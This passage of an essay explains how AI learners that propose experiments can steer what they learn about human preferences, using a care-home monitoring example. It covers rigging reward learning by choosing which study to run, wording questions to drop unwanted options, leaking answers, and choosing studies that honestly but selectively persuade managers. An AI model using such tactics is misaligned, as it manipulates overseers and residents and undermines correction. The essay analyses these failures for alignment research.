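3. It imagines that the theory is true and that people have run the experiment, and draws an outcome.
4. It computes log₂ [P(outcome | theory, experiment) / P(outcome | experiment)], which is positive if the theory made the outcome more likely than it would otherwise have been.
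5. The estimator learns to predict that number from the description of the experiment alone.
6. The generator trains against the estimator, and learns to produce experiments more often the higher their estimated gain. The method for this last step is called a GFlowNet.

For the trial, there are four possible combinations in steps 2 and 3:

| Theory drawn | Imagined outcome | How often | Number to predict |
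| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Want monitoring | Yes | 0.27 | 1.40 |
| Want monitoring | No | 0.03 | −2.72 |
| Don't want monitoring | Yes | 0.07 | −1.77 |
| Don't want monitoring | No | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The estimator is given neither the theory nor the outcome, so its best prediction is the average information gain. This is the expected information gain calculated earlier, 0.46. After training on enough examples, the estimator can score new proposals without simulating outcomes.

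A GFlowNet produces a variety of good experiments, whereas an ordinary optimiser would return the same best one every time. The variety seems useful here because the managers may refuse the first proposal. The search might also find a way to tamper with the source of the information instead of learning from it. To guard against this, Bengio and colleagues would exclude such experiments and have the AI treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

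What worries me less than the search is — more precisely, what the search cannot fix is — the imagined outcomes.

The estimator's training examples all come from the AI's own model of how people behave, so the estimator learns every mistake in that model, and more training only makes it reproduce those mistakes more closely.

### What active preference learning achieves

In active preference learning, the learner picks the questions and a person answers them, usually by saying which of two options they prefer. Much of the early work was on robots. The robot shows two ways of moving, A and B, and assumes that the person chooses A with probability

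P(A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

where R is the person's reward function. If A is better by 1, the person picks it 73 per cent of the time. The robot then shows the pair with the highest expected information gain.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) improves on this for robots that have already watched a person do the task. Someone who demonstrates how to carry a mug of coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but forget to keep away from people. A standard learner concludes that the distance to people hardly matters, and spends its first questions undoing that belief. Merker and colleagues' robot works out which features the person neglected, resets its beliefs about them to "don't know", and tells the person to concentrate on them. In simulations with a robot arm, resetting the beliefs did up to 30.8 per cent better than the standard method when the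 robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, resetting the beliefs and telling people what to concentrate on each helped significantly, and doing both helped more.

Another approach is to collect ratings of hypothetical behaviour. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2020), Siddharth Reddy and colleagues had a learner generate stretches of behaviour, including dangerous ones, and collect ratings of them before it took any action. They tested this with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game. In 2022, Matthew Rahtz and colleagues applied the method in a three-dimensional simulated world, with human contractors giving the feedback, and reported about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

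For the care service, this would mean describing a month with sensors instead of installing any. This is cheap and hurts nobody, but people may judge poorly from a description. Laidlaw and Russell warn that questions about abstract comparisons can give biased answers because people tend to choose differently when they read about options than when they live with them (the description–experience gap).

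Language models can now write the questions as well. Choudhury and colleagues' method prompts a model to list hypotheses that might explain the answers so far, and discards any that contradict those answers. The model then generates several multiple-choice questions and, for each hypothesis, gives the probability of each answer. The method uses these probabilities to compute each question's expected information gain, and selects the question with the highest. In their illustration, the task is to identify a famous man born in the twentieth century. "Is this person European?" scores 0.80 bits, because it splits the candidates about evenly and has a clear answer for each. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" scores 0.01 bits, because the answer would be almost as uncertain even if the person's identity were known.

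They tested the method on the game of 20 Questions with six models from 2024 and three sets of 100 targets. Compared with simply asking the model for a good question, it raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o went from 45 to 93 per cent on animals, from 45 to 86 on celebrities and from 34 to 64 on things. Two variants show where the improvement came from. When GPT-4o saw the same candidate questions but picked the most informative one by its own judgement, it reached 70 per cent on animals. When it kept the hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, it reached only 25. So the arithmetic helps, but it depends on an honest list of what is still possible. (Newer models may need less help with both.)

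The method helped less with preferences, though it still led to better recommendations than the alternatives in a test that asked 200 simulated film fans five questions each. The improvement was clearest when the model asking the questions and the model playing the fan came from different families. This is mildly encouraging, since real people won't answer as the questioner expects either.

M R and colleagues removed some of the details from descriptions of images, then trained a language model to recover them by questioning a simulated user who knew the full description. They rewarded the model according to the share of missing details it recovered. In a preregistered study with 76 participants and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped people match a reference image significantly better, with fewer questions and in less time. But these people had an image to match, so every question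 had a right answer. A resident who has never lived with sensors may have no answer yet, and no study of this kind shows that the same methods would produce one.

### When the model of people is wrong

Every calculation so far has relied on the learner's own model of how people respond. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that a method of this kind uses its model twice, to choose the data and then to interpret them, so an error in the model harms both steps.

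Suppose the residents don't want monitoring. The learner's model predicts that such residents would accept sensors in a trial only 10 per cent of the time, but 60 per cent accept because they don't like to disappoint the staff. The learner runs the trial with twenty residents, one after another, and typically gets 12 acceptances and 8 refusals. Under its model, each acceptance multiplies the odds that residents want monitoring by 9, and each refusal divides them by 9. Together, the twenty results multiply the odds by 9⁴, or 6,561, which raises the learner's probability that residents want monitoring from 0.3 to 0.9996.

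An anonymous questionnaire would have avoided this. If it really is right 70 per cent of the time, twenty copies would typically return 6 "yes" and 14 "no" answers, and the probability would fall to about 0.0005. But the learner never proposes the questionnaire, because its model treats it as the trial with a quarter of the results flipped at random. Under that model, the trial is expected to yield more bits at any probability short of certainty.

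The learner has used Blackwell monotonicity, the principle that one experiment can't be more useful than another if its results are only a noisier copy of the other's. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (Callahan and Catanach, 2026) shows that this principle fails when the model is wrong. The experiments ranked as most informative can then amplify the model's error and lead to confident but false conclusions.

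Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, give a way to measure the damage. Their expected generalised information gain is

EGIG(x) = E_true[log₂ (P_model(θ | y) / P_model(θ))]

The learner still updates with its own model, but the score is now averaged over outcomes drawn from the true model. In the care service the trial now scores −0.32 bits, so on average the managers would be better off not running it. The questionnaire still scores 0.10 bits. Nobody knows the true model, so Catanach and Das suggest trying a set of plausible ones, or checking how sensitive the score is to small changes in the model. Callahan and Catanach replace the old principle with new axioms for experiments under a wrong model, and prove that this score satisfies them.

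A learner can also keep a wrong model because it never runs the experiment that would reveal the error. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two experiments. The learner doesn't know the average result of the first, and takes for granted that the average result of the second is zero. It therefore expects to learn nothing from the second experiment, while it expects to learn less from each repetition of the first, but always something. A learner that looks only one step ahead will repeat the first experiment for ever, and won't find out if it is wrong about the second. In the care service, a learner that knows it is unsure about bedrooms but assumes that nobody cares about corridors would keep asking about bedrooms. The review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) describes the same problem in practice, warning of occasional catastrophic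 cases in which a method gets stuck on similar experiments and collects poor data.

### Guarding against a wrong model

The simplest remedy is a larger model, which *Optimal experimental design* (2024), another review, calls the natural response. The designers could add a hypothesis that some residents accept sensors out of politeness, and the learner would then look for experiments that distinguish politeness from enthusiasm. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the Scientist AI every theory that human scientists have already proposed, so that it at least doesn't overlook any of those. They compare the search for theories to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The person can't rule out another mountain without visiting every spot.

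Other methods accept that the model is wrong and try to limit the consequences. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) changes the updating rule, both for choosing the experiment and for interpreting the result, so that errors in the model matter less. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the choice as a game against an opponent who picks an unfavourable model, and looks for the experiment that does best against that model. The protection this gives presumably depends on how wrong a model the opponent is allowed to pick.

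Tang and colleagues split the learner's prediction error into three parts. The first is the error that even the best version of its model would make, which no choice of data can change. The second is the distance between that best version and the version the learner arrives at. The third depends on whether those two errors point the same way and reinforce each other, or point opposite ways and partly cancel. So they score an experiment on how informative it is, whether it resembles the situations the learner will later have to predict, and whether it counteracts the model's error. In their tests, this did better than aiming for information alone. The requirement of resemblance is easy to apply in the care service: some of the data should come from ordinary residents on ordinary days, even if volunteers in a trial would in theory be more informative.

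Ma and colleagues go furthest, because their learner can reject its whole set of theories as inadequate. It proposes a change to the theory and an experiment that would show whether the change is necessary. The learner must use the revised theory to predict each result before seeing it. It then multiplies together the probabilities that the revised theory assigned to the results, and divides by the same product for the version of the old theory that fits best in hindsight. To keep the overall risk of discarding a correct theory below 5 per cent, it gives up its first theory only when this ratio reaches 40.

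In the example of the polite residents, a revised theory that predicted 60 per cent acceptance would reach a ratio of about 500 after 12 acceptances in 20. Ordinary updating misses this because it compares the two original readings only with each other. Twelve acceptances would be very unlikely under either reading, but less unlikely if residents want monitoring, so updating favours that reading.

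A more flexible theory is harder to disprove. Suppose the learner's theory allows any share of the residents to want monitoring. Then 60 per cent acceptance in the trial fits a share of 62.5 per cent, and 30 per cent "yes" answers on the questionnaire fit a share of zero. The theory can fit either result alone, but no single share explains both. Ma and colleagues therefore require one version of the theory to account for all the experiments at once. Their method identified the missing mechanism in 89.5 per cent of 400 simulated systems, using at most 32 experiments in each. When they refitted the theory to each experiment separately, the figure fell to 70.5 per cent. It was 57.75 per cent when they chose experiments on which the existing candidate theories disagreed, which is close to the usual practice.

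They also tested the learner on 200 systems whose true mechanism it couldn't express. It reported that its library of theories was insufficient in 88 per cent of them and endorsed a false theory in 5.5 per cent. These were systems of equations, and residents will be messier. Still, the managers would want to know when none of the learner's theories fits, and a learner that only maximises information about which of its existing theories is true can't tell them.

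### Cost, harm and changes in the people

Expected information gain ignores the cost of an experiment. If a month-long trial is expected to yield more bits than a question at breakfast, the learner chooses the trial, even if it costs a thousand times as much. This is easy to fix in principle. Iqbal and Rainforth add the cost of the data to the loss, as they do with the units that the manufacturer destroys, and the learner stops when another experiment would cost more than it is worth.

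Harm is harder to account for. Disconnecting a resident's call button would distinguish between two reward functions that predict the same behaviour while the button works, so it might be an excellent experiment if judged only by how many bits of information it yields. The designers could assign a penalty to such harms, but the right penalty sometimes depends on what the learner is trying to find out. A month of monitoring would seriously harm residents if they hate it but benefit them if they like it, and the learner in the care service gives a probability of 0.7 that they hate it. Some experiments should be ruled out whatever they would reveal, which is why Bengio and colleagues put a separate guardrail on the generator.

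The formula also assumes that the experiment does not change θ. As Choudhury and colleagues note, the learner's present beliefs about θ must not depend on which question it is about to ask. A questionnaire about film tastes probably meets that condition, but a month with sensors in the bedroom may not. Suppose residents get so used to the sensors that 95 per cent of the time they end up wanting them, whatever they wanted before. A learner that measured its uncertainty about their wishes at the end of the trial would see it fall from 0.88 bits to 0.29, and would record a gain of about 0.6 bits. That is more than the honest trial yields, but none of it is information about what the residents wanted when the trial began.

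## How a learner can steer what it learns by choosing what to ask

A learner with a stake in the result has a reason to choose questions that will get the answers it wants, like the agent that wouldn't ask whether it should bake cakes. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when a learner can steer what it learns in this way and how much it will give up to do so.

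### The child and the two parents

Their running example is a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child chooses one parent to ask, the parent always names one of the two careers, and the child permanently adopts that career's reward function. Banking is easier to do well in, so a child who adopts the banker's reward function scores 10, compared with 1 for the doctor's.

How much that decision matters depends on what the child believes about the parents.

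| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The learning process is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

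If the parents agree, the child can learn their answer from either one. If the child already knows that they will give different answers, choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a career, and the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this isn't really learning. The problem is less obvious when all four combinations of answers are equally likely. The child can't push towards banking, because each parent is equally likely to recommend it. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the career depends on which of them the child happened to ask.

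To put this in formulas, let h be the complete history of what the learner has done and observed, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process gives to the reward function R after that history. The learner's policy π determines what it asks. A process is unriggable if the average

Σ_h P(h | π) P(R | h)

is the same for every policy π, and if this holds from every point the learner might reach along the way. Otherwise the process is riggable. (This version is enough for two candidate goals. For the general case, Armstrong and colleagues average the reward functions themselves.)

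Being uninfluenceable is a stricter condition. Let μ stand for a possible world, such as the one in which both parents would say "banker". A process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule P(R | μ) assigns reward functions to worlds, and

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The learner then works out which world it is in, and that world determines the goal. The learner's actions affect what it learns only through the evidence they produce.

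The case with four combinations fails this test. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking while this world is still possible, so banking must be the right career in it. By the same reasoning, medicine must also be the right career in it if a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of medicine, so no fixed rule can make the child certain in both cases.

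In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey guessed at the difference between uninfluenceable and unriggable processes by comparing them to drugs in medical trials. An uninfluenceable process would be like a drug that has no effect on any patient, while an unriggable one would be like a drug that has no effect on average but may cure some patients and harm as many others.

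### Diaries, ghosts and wasted reward

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. Whatever the learner chooses to ask, its probabilities for the possible worlds obey conservation of expected evidence, and so do its probabilities for the goals, because the world determines the goal.

The converse holds only in part. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one that gives the learner the same average reward function after every history, and so the same best behaviour. The construction may require a larger set of possible worlds. The essay *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child hears each answer with the same probability as when the four combinations were equally likely, but now a single fact, the ghost's opinion,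 determines the answer whichever parent the child asks.

The two situations begin to differ once the child can find out more. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and reads that she favours banking. Asking her now leads to banking for certain, while asking the father still leads to it with probability one half, so the process has become riggable. The ghost's diary would change what the child expects from both parents by the same amount. A process that is unriggable but influenceable therefore depends on a coincidence in the learner's beliefs, which true information tends to disrupt. A value learner that reads a lot of what people write will come across a lot of information like that in the mother's diary.

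Rigging can also be wasteful. A policy sacrifices reward with certainty if some other policy is guaranteed to do better by every reward function the learner might adopt. Suppose the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" also faces a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up in. Asking the father is now better for both a banker and a doctor, but the child still asks the mother because 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. Rohin Shah's more familiar example in the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest, is a student who should start her project today whatever the deadline is, but instead spends today persuading her teacher to extend it.

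Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Not every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice, but they prove that any of them would if its candidate reward functions were replaced with certain others and nothing else changed.

### A coin and a game of chess

A learner can reverse every individual result while leaving the average unchanged, so it is not enough for designers to check that a process is unriggable.

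In the paper's example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess. The toss also decides whether its reward function gives 1 for a white win or 1 for a black win, matching the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the reward functions but not the sides. It gets each reward function half the time whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

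If a ballot on monitoring is equally likely to go either way, a learner that swaps the labels on the two boxes before anyone votes makes the verdict always wrong, yet "wants monitoring" is as likely to win as before. The learner would have a reason to do this if the wrong verdict were usually easier to act on. At the care service's actual odds, the swap would meet the definition, because it would raise the expected probability of "wants monitoring" from 0.3 to 0.7. It falls outside the definition only at even odds, or when the learner can offset each shift in probability with another.

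Shah raises the same problem with his student example. The student could arrange for early deadlines to fall on easy projects and late ones on hard projects, without changing how often she gets each. He suspects that even an uninfluenceable process would allow this, depending on how one defines "uninfluenceable".

### Three ways to go wrong on a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues simulated the parents example on a 4-by-3 grid. The money is one step north of the learner's starting square, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west, and the mother two steps east. The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every step. Before asking either parent, the learner gives each function a weight of one half.

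They trained the learner with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each set of beliefs. For comparison, they trained a second learner whose goal was defined as whatever the mother would say if asked. They also used the mother's answer to calculate the first learner's true score.

| Belief about the parents | What the first learner does | Its score by its own count | Its true score | Second learner's score |
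| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either career equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

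In the first result, the learner asks the mother a question whose answer it already knows, because its rule changes its goal only after she answers. It walks five steps to reach her and come back, while the second learner goes straight to the money.

In the second case, the first learner again knows the answer, but this time it scores higher by not asking. If it asks either parent, the best it can get is a stethoscope worth 1. If it asks neither, the money still counts for half of 10, which leaves 4.9 after subtracting 0.1 for one step. By the mother's answer the money is worth nothing, so the learner's true reward is -0.1.

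When all four combinations are equally likely, the first learner goes to the father because he is closer. If the parents agree, it earns 5.2 on average. If they disagree, it fetches the wrong thing and earns −0.3, for an overall average of 2.45.

The simulation has only 36 possible states, and the researchers built the flawed rule into it, so it can only confirm the arithmetic. The true scores also depend on their decision to treat the mother as right. If they had chosen the father, the learner that walked to him would have had a perfect record. Still, the refusal to ask would be hard to spot in practice, because the learner's own count looks good and nobody can examine a question it never asked.

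### Choosing a study instead of a parent

In the care service, the learner chooses a study, as the child chose a parent. Suppose the designers have told it to adopt whatever the first completed study finds. As in the example, they give it a score of 10 if it learns that residents want monitoring and 1 if it learns that they don't. A month's trial with volunteers would have an 80 per cent chance of finding that residents want monitoring, and private interviews with every resident would have a 30 per cent chance. The learner's expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 if it proposes the trial and 3.7 if it proposes the interviews. It therefore proposes the trial, which steers what it learns without anyone having to falsify anything.

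The fault lies in taking the finding at face value. Suppose the trial favours monitoring 94 per cent of the time if residents want it and 74 per cent of the time if they don't. A learner that knew this and applied Bayes' rule would move from 0.3 to only 0.35 after a favourable trial, and down to 0.09 after an unfavourable one. Those two figures average out at 0.3, and so would the probabilities after the interviews, so picking one study over the other no longer pushes the conclusion in either direction. (Human readers who do this sum correctly can still be open to steering, by a different route that the theory of Bayesian persuasion describes.)

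Failures similar to all three on the grid could happen here. The learner might put residents through a study whose result everyone can predict, because its rule counts only completed studies. It might never propose the interviews, or it might consult relatives because they are easy to reach by phone.

The learner can also rig a study by wording a question to leave out an answer it doesn't want. In Shah's example, a student expects to hear that her project is due this week, so she asks whether it is due next week or the week after, and the teacher says next week. Similarly, a questionnaire that offers residents only "sensors at night" or "sensors day and night" leaves out the option of no sensors.

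*Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives an example of a learner that reveals the answer to the people it is questioning. A bot guards the private part of a forum and earns its reward by admitting users who are entitled to enter, which it checks by asking for a password. As long as it can only ask, the learning process is uninfluenceable. Once it can send users other messages, it has an incentive to tell them the password while appearing to ask for it. A learner that proposes experiments could do something similar through the information sheet that most studies give participants, because it drafts that sheet.

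### Whether better updating is enough

Shah would explain these examples differently. The designers train the part of the system that acts but leave its rule for updating fixed, so the acting part learns to exploit the rule. In his example, Alice prefers apples to bananas, and the robot's rule is that Alice likes whatever she eats. Because the robot finds apples easier to grasp, it learns to throw the bananas away. Alice then eats an apple because there is nothing else, and the robot concludes that she likes apples. The conclusion is true, but the robot would have reached it even if it were false.

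His remedy is to train both parts together, as in an assistance game, where the human knows the reward function, the assistant doesn't, and both receive the same reward. The assistant tries to maximize the reward expected under its initial beliefs about the reward function, so it gains nothing by tricking itself. Early assistance games had about ten or fewer possible goals, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preference change from round to round, but it also proves that learning to assist optimally has fundamental limits in one version of the problem.

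Armstrong replied to Shah in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. He argued that an assistant still needs assumptions connecting what people do with what they want, and that bad assumptions can produce the same behaviour without any rigging. Suppose a person would refuse heroin if asked now but would say yes if given it first and asked afterwards. An assistant that assumes people know their own reward function must find one that fits both answers, such as one in which heroin is valuable to a person who receives it before being asked. The best policy under that reward function is to give the person heroin without asking.

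Shah agreed that this was a serious problem, but he claimed only that the best policy in an assistance game won't rig the learning process relative to that game's prior, though other things may still go wrong. Armstrong accepted that, provided that the prior and the updates concern things the AI can't influence. He added that some rules only appear to meet this condition. His undecided cake baker, which starts at fifty-fifty and updates on what its programmers say, seems to have a prior and an update, but it can rig the process completely.

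The two seem to disagree mainly about which failure to expect first. For the care service, either view implies that somebody has to inspect the learning rule itself. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from the reward a learner ends up maximising whether the learning process is riggable.

### A veto over a list the learner wrote

The child can ask a parent without permission, but the learner in the loop can only propose a shortlist from which the managers choose. Needing their permission protects less against rigging than one might hope, because the definition of rigging covers any policy, including one for writing shortlists. The managers' choice counts as one of the steps between the learner's action and the result.

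Suppose there are six possible studies, which would return the finding "wants monitoring" 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. The learner submits three, the managers draw one at random, and the learner adopts its finding. The learner will end up with "wants monitoring" 50 per cent of the time if it submits the first three studies, and 20 per cent if it submits the last three. The managers make the final selection in both cases, but the learner still moves the result by 30 percentage points. Suspicious managers could always pick the listed study least favourable to monitoring, but this wouldn't help, because the two figures would become 40 and 10 per cent, which are just as far apart.

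A veto narrows the range. If the managers recognise that the 60 per cent study is badly designed and refuse to consider it, the most the learner can get from a list of three is 40 per cent, and the range shrinks to 20 points. To eliminate the range entirely, the managers would have to refuse every study whose expected finding differs from the rest. They would need to predict the findings about as well as the learner does, and if they could do that, they would have little need for the learner.

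The veto also gives the learner a new way to prevent any study from taking place. If the learner does better when nothing changes, it can submit three studies that no decent manager would approve. The managers refuse them all, and the sensors stay in their boxes. The result is the same as if the learner had refused to ask, but the refusal appears to come from the managers.

Humans could write the list of studies themselves or draw the studies from a fixed pool. This removes the learner's influence over the list, but it can also make the questions less informative. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) compares a learner that chooses which human teacher to question with one that is assigned a teacher at random. In a conference recommendation task, the learner that chose asked more informative questions and consistently earned more reward. The one with random teachers typically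 failed to identify the best option. A compromise might be to let the learner choose freely among studies but prevent it from gaining anything by its choice.

### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what is in the envelope, so the process is uninfluenceable. If we tell it to maximise whatever reward function will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write that function itself. But we could tell it to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope by then if we had never turned the agent on. It can still put its own reward function in the envelope, but doing so gives no evidence about what the envelope would have contained if the agent had stayed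 off.

In general, the designers fix a default policy π. For each possible world, they define the right reward function as whatever the original learning process would have concluded if the learner had followed π there:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h)

This is exactly the kind of fixed rule from worlds to goals that makes a process uninfluenceable. The second learner on the grid works like this, with "go to the mother" as its default. (The oracle that earns its reward only from answers nobody reads is a relative of the same idea.)

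The managers could choose the private interviews as their default and define the residents' preference as what those interviews would have found if the learner had proposed nothing. The learner may still suggest the volunteers' trial, since the trial gives some evidence of what people would have said in the interviews, but it can no longer count the trial's finding as the answer. Coaching the interviewers would make the learner's evidence less reliable without changing the preference it is trying to learn.

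The paper's appendix also describes a purely algebraic repair. After each action, the designers add a correction to the learnt reward function that keeps its average at what it would have been under the default policy. This makes the process unriggable, but the corrected goals can be odd. In a small example, the learner's goal becomes 1.5 times one reward function minus 0.5 times the other. A learner with such a goal for the care service could earn reward by pestering the residents who want to be left alone.

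The biggest difficulty with the counterfactual version is that the designers must get it right in advance. If a learning process consists of asking a parent, someone has to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the learner can use, and Armstrong and colleagues leave that problem open. A mistake in the default stays in the goal. If the planned interviews contain a confusing question about privacy and the residents complain about it in the first week, the learner's goal is still what the confusing interviews would have found. It treats the complaint only as evidence of what those findings would have been.

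The managers will want to correct it. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which humans can modify while it is running "will almost certainly be riggable", because the learner can then act to bring about the modifications that suit it. They hope for processes that are almost unriggable and easier to change, but they don't offer one. This is a problem for the loop, because people are included mainly so that they can change their minds about the experiments.

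The learner must also reason about a situation that may never occur. In a comment on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs. If the managers always turn the learner on, then when it supposes they hadn't, it might imagine that a fire or a bankruptcy stopped them, and ask what the residents would have wanted in that case. The managers could make the supposition less far-fetched by occasionally leaving the learner off at random.

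Fixing the goal also does not protect the people whose behaviour it refers to. If the learner is certain from the start that its task is to maximise how often residents say they feel safe, the learning process is trivially uninfluenceable, because there is nothing left to learn. But the learner still has an incentive to get residents to say they feel safe by any means its proposals allow, including giving them sedatives.

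A person may have no settled preferences for the learner to discover, because the learner can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob never wants to see them now, but he always would if the AI made him a believer. Leaving Bob alone seems right here, but if he had started as a believer, a rule of serving his initial preferences would keep showing him conspiracy theories. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either leaves room for influence the person might not want or is so cautious that, in many settings, the AI may do nothing.

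*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how far and how fast people's preferences may drift from where a baseline policy would have taken them. It acknowledges that the appropriate baseline depends on context and is minimal intervention only in some cases. The managers could use either a month without sensors or a month with sensors that any resident may switch off as the baseline, and the residents might give different answers at the end of each.

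## How honest results can still steer the humans who read them

If the managers of the care service apply Bayes' rule correctly, any study will, on average, leave their probability that residents want monitoring at 0.3, where it started. But they install sensors once that probability reaches 0.5, so an AI whose goal is to get sensors installed can choose the study most likely to raise it that far.

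In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the paper that gave the theory its name, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far honest results can steer the person who reads them. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and convicts if it reaches 0.5, so the arithmetic is the same as in the care service example.

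### A study that comes back "yes" too easily

Suppose the proposer wants sensors in the building whether or not the residents do. It proposes a study that always gives a "yes" if residents want monitoring, and gives one with probability 3/7 if they don't. A popular nurse might ask the question, so that some groups of residents agree just to please her. The managers know both probabilities, know what the proposer wants, and interpret the result correctly.

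In a group of 100 care services like this one, residents want monitoring in 30, and all 30 of those studies come back "yes". In the other 70, three studies in seven come back "yes", which adds another 30. A manager who sees a "yes" is therefore in one of 60 services, and residents want monitoring in half of them. The probability is exactly 0.5, so the manager installs the sensors. A "no" comes only from services where residents don't want them.

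So the managers install sensors in 60 services out of 100, though residents want them in only 30. Their decisions are right in 70 services, the same number as if they had run no study and installed nothing. The study has only changed the kind of mistake they make, so that 30 groups of residents live with sensors they don't want instead of 30 groups going without sensors they want.

| Study | Installations per 100 services | Right decisions per 100 | Expected information gain, in bits |
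| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Questionnaire, right 70 per cent of the time | 42 | 70 | 0.10 |
| The proposer's study | 60 | 70 | 0.28 |
| Trial, right 90 per cent of the time | 34 | 90 | 0.46 |
| A study that is always right | 30 | 100 | 0.88 |

Managers who ranked proposals by information gain would put the proposer's study well ahead of the questionnaire because it removes 0.28 of their 0.88 bits of uncertainty, even though the study has no value for their decision.

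The proposer can't do better than 60 per cent. Managers install only when their probability is at least 0.5, and their probabilities must average 0.3, so the chance of an installation is at most 0.3 / 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the best study for a proposer tends to leave the reader certain she is right when she does what the proposer likes least, and usually indifferent between two actions when she does what it wants.

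A long record in which the managers are certain when they refuse but barely persuaded when they approve might therefore reveal that the proposer is steering them. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) develops a formal test of whether a set of observed choices fits the theory of Bayesian persuasion, without assuming anything about the persuader's preferences. A single borderline result is weak evidence of steering, because a "yes" on the ordinary questionnaire, which nobody designed to steer, also takes the managers to exactly 0.5.

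All this assumes that the proposer can't hide or distort the outcome once the study has begun. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that this is a strong assumption, but defend it with cases such as drug trials, which companies must register before they enrol anyone. The loop in the care service meets it almost automatically, because the proposal is in writing and other people run the study and report the result. This restriction can even help the proposer. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader who remains free to hide or distort results never gains more than one who doesn't, and may gain less, because the reader has reason to doubt its reports.

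### The same effect from a fair questionnaire

The managers might refuse any study that produces so many false "yes" results. The proposer can then achieve its goal with the questionnaire, which errs equally in both directions.

The managers' starting odds are 3 to 7. Each "yes" on the questionnaire multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each "no" divides them by 7/3, so a single "yes" makes them even. The proposer asks for one questionnaire. If it comes back "no", the proposer suggests that the managers make sure by running another, and it goes on suggesting this until the "yes" results outnumber the "no" results by one. If residents want monitoring, that moment comes sooner or later. If they don't, each copy has a 0.3 chance of a "yes", and the chance that "yes" ever takes the lead is 0.3 / 0.7, or 3/7. (This is a standard result about random walks, and it assumes that the errors are independent.)

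The series of fair questionnaires therefore amounts to repeating the steering study. Limiting the number of copies doesn't help much. The managers install sensors in 42 out of 100 services if they allow one copy, 51 if they allow three, and 55 if they allow five.

*Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* (Ni, Shen and Tang, 2023) studies persuaders who may use only certain experiments but can choose each one after seeing the last result. A sequence can achieve more than any single permitted experiment, and in some cases as much as the persuader could achieve with no restrictions. The paper also proves that whenever a best sequence exists, there is one in which each choice depends only on the reader's current belief. Here the rule would be to ask again if that belief is below 0.5. Managers who vet each questionnaire separately will find nothing wrong, so they need to agree in advance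 when the series will end.

### What protects a reader who sees everything

With some statistical tests, stopping as soon as the results look good is cheating, but it doesn't mislead a reader who uses Bayes' rule. Iqbal and Rainforth explain why in an appendix on the ethics of their method.

Let z stand for what the residents want, x₁ for the first study, y₁ for its result, and D₁ for the record of both. The probability of the whole record D is

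P(D | z) = π(x₁) P(y₁ | z, x₁) × π(x₂ | D₁) P(y₂ | z, x₂) × …

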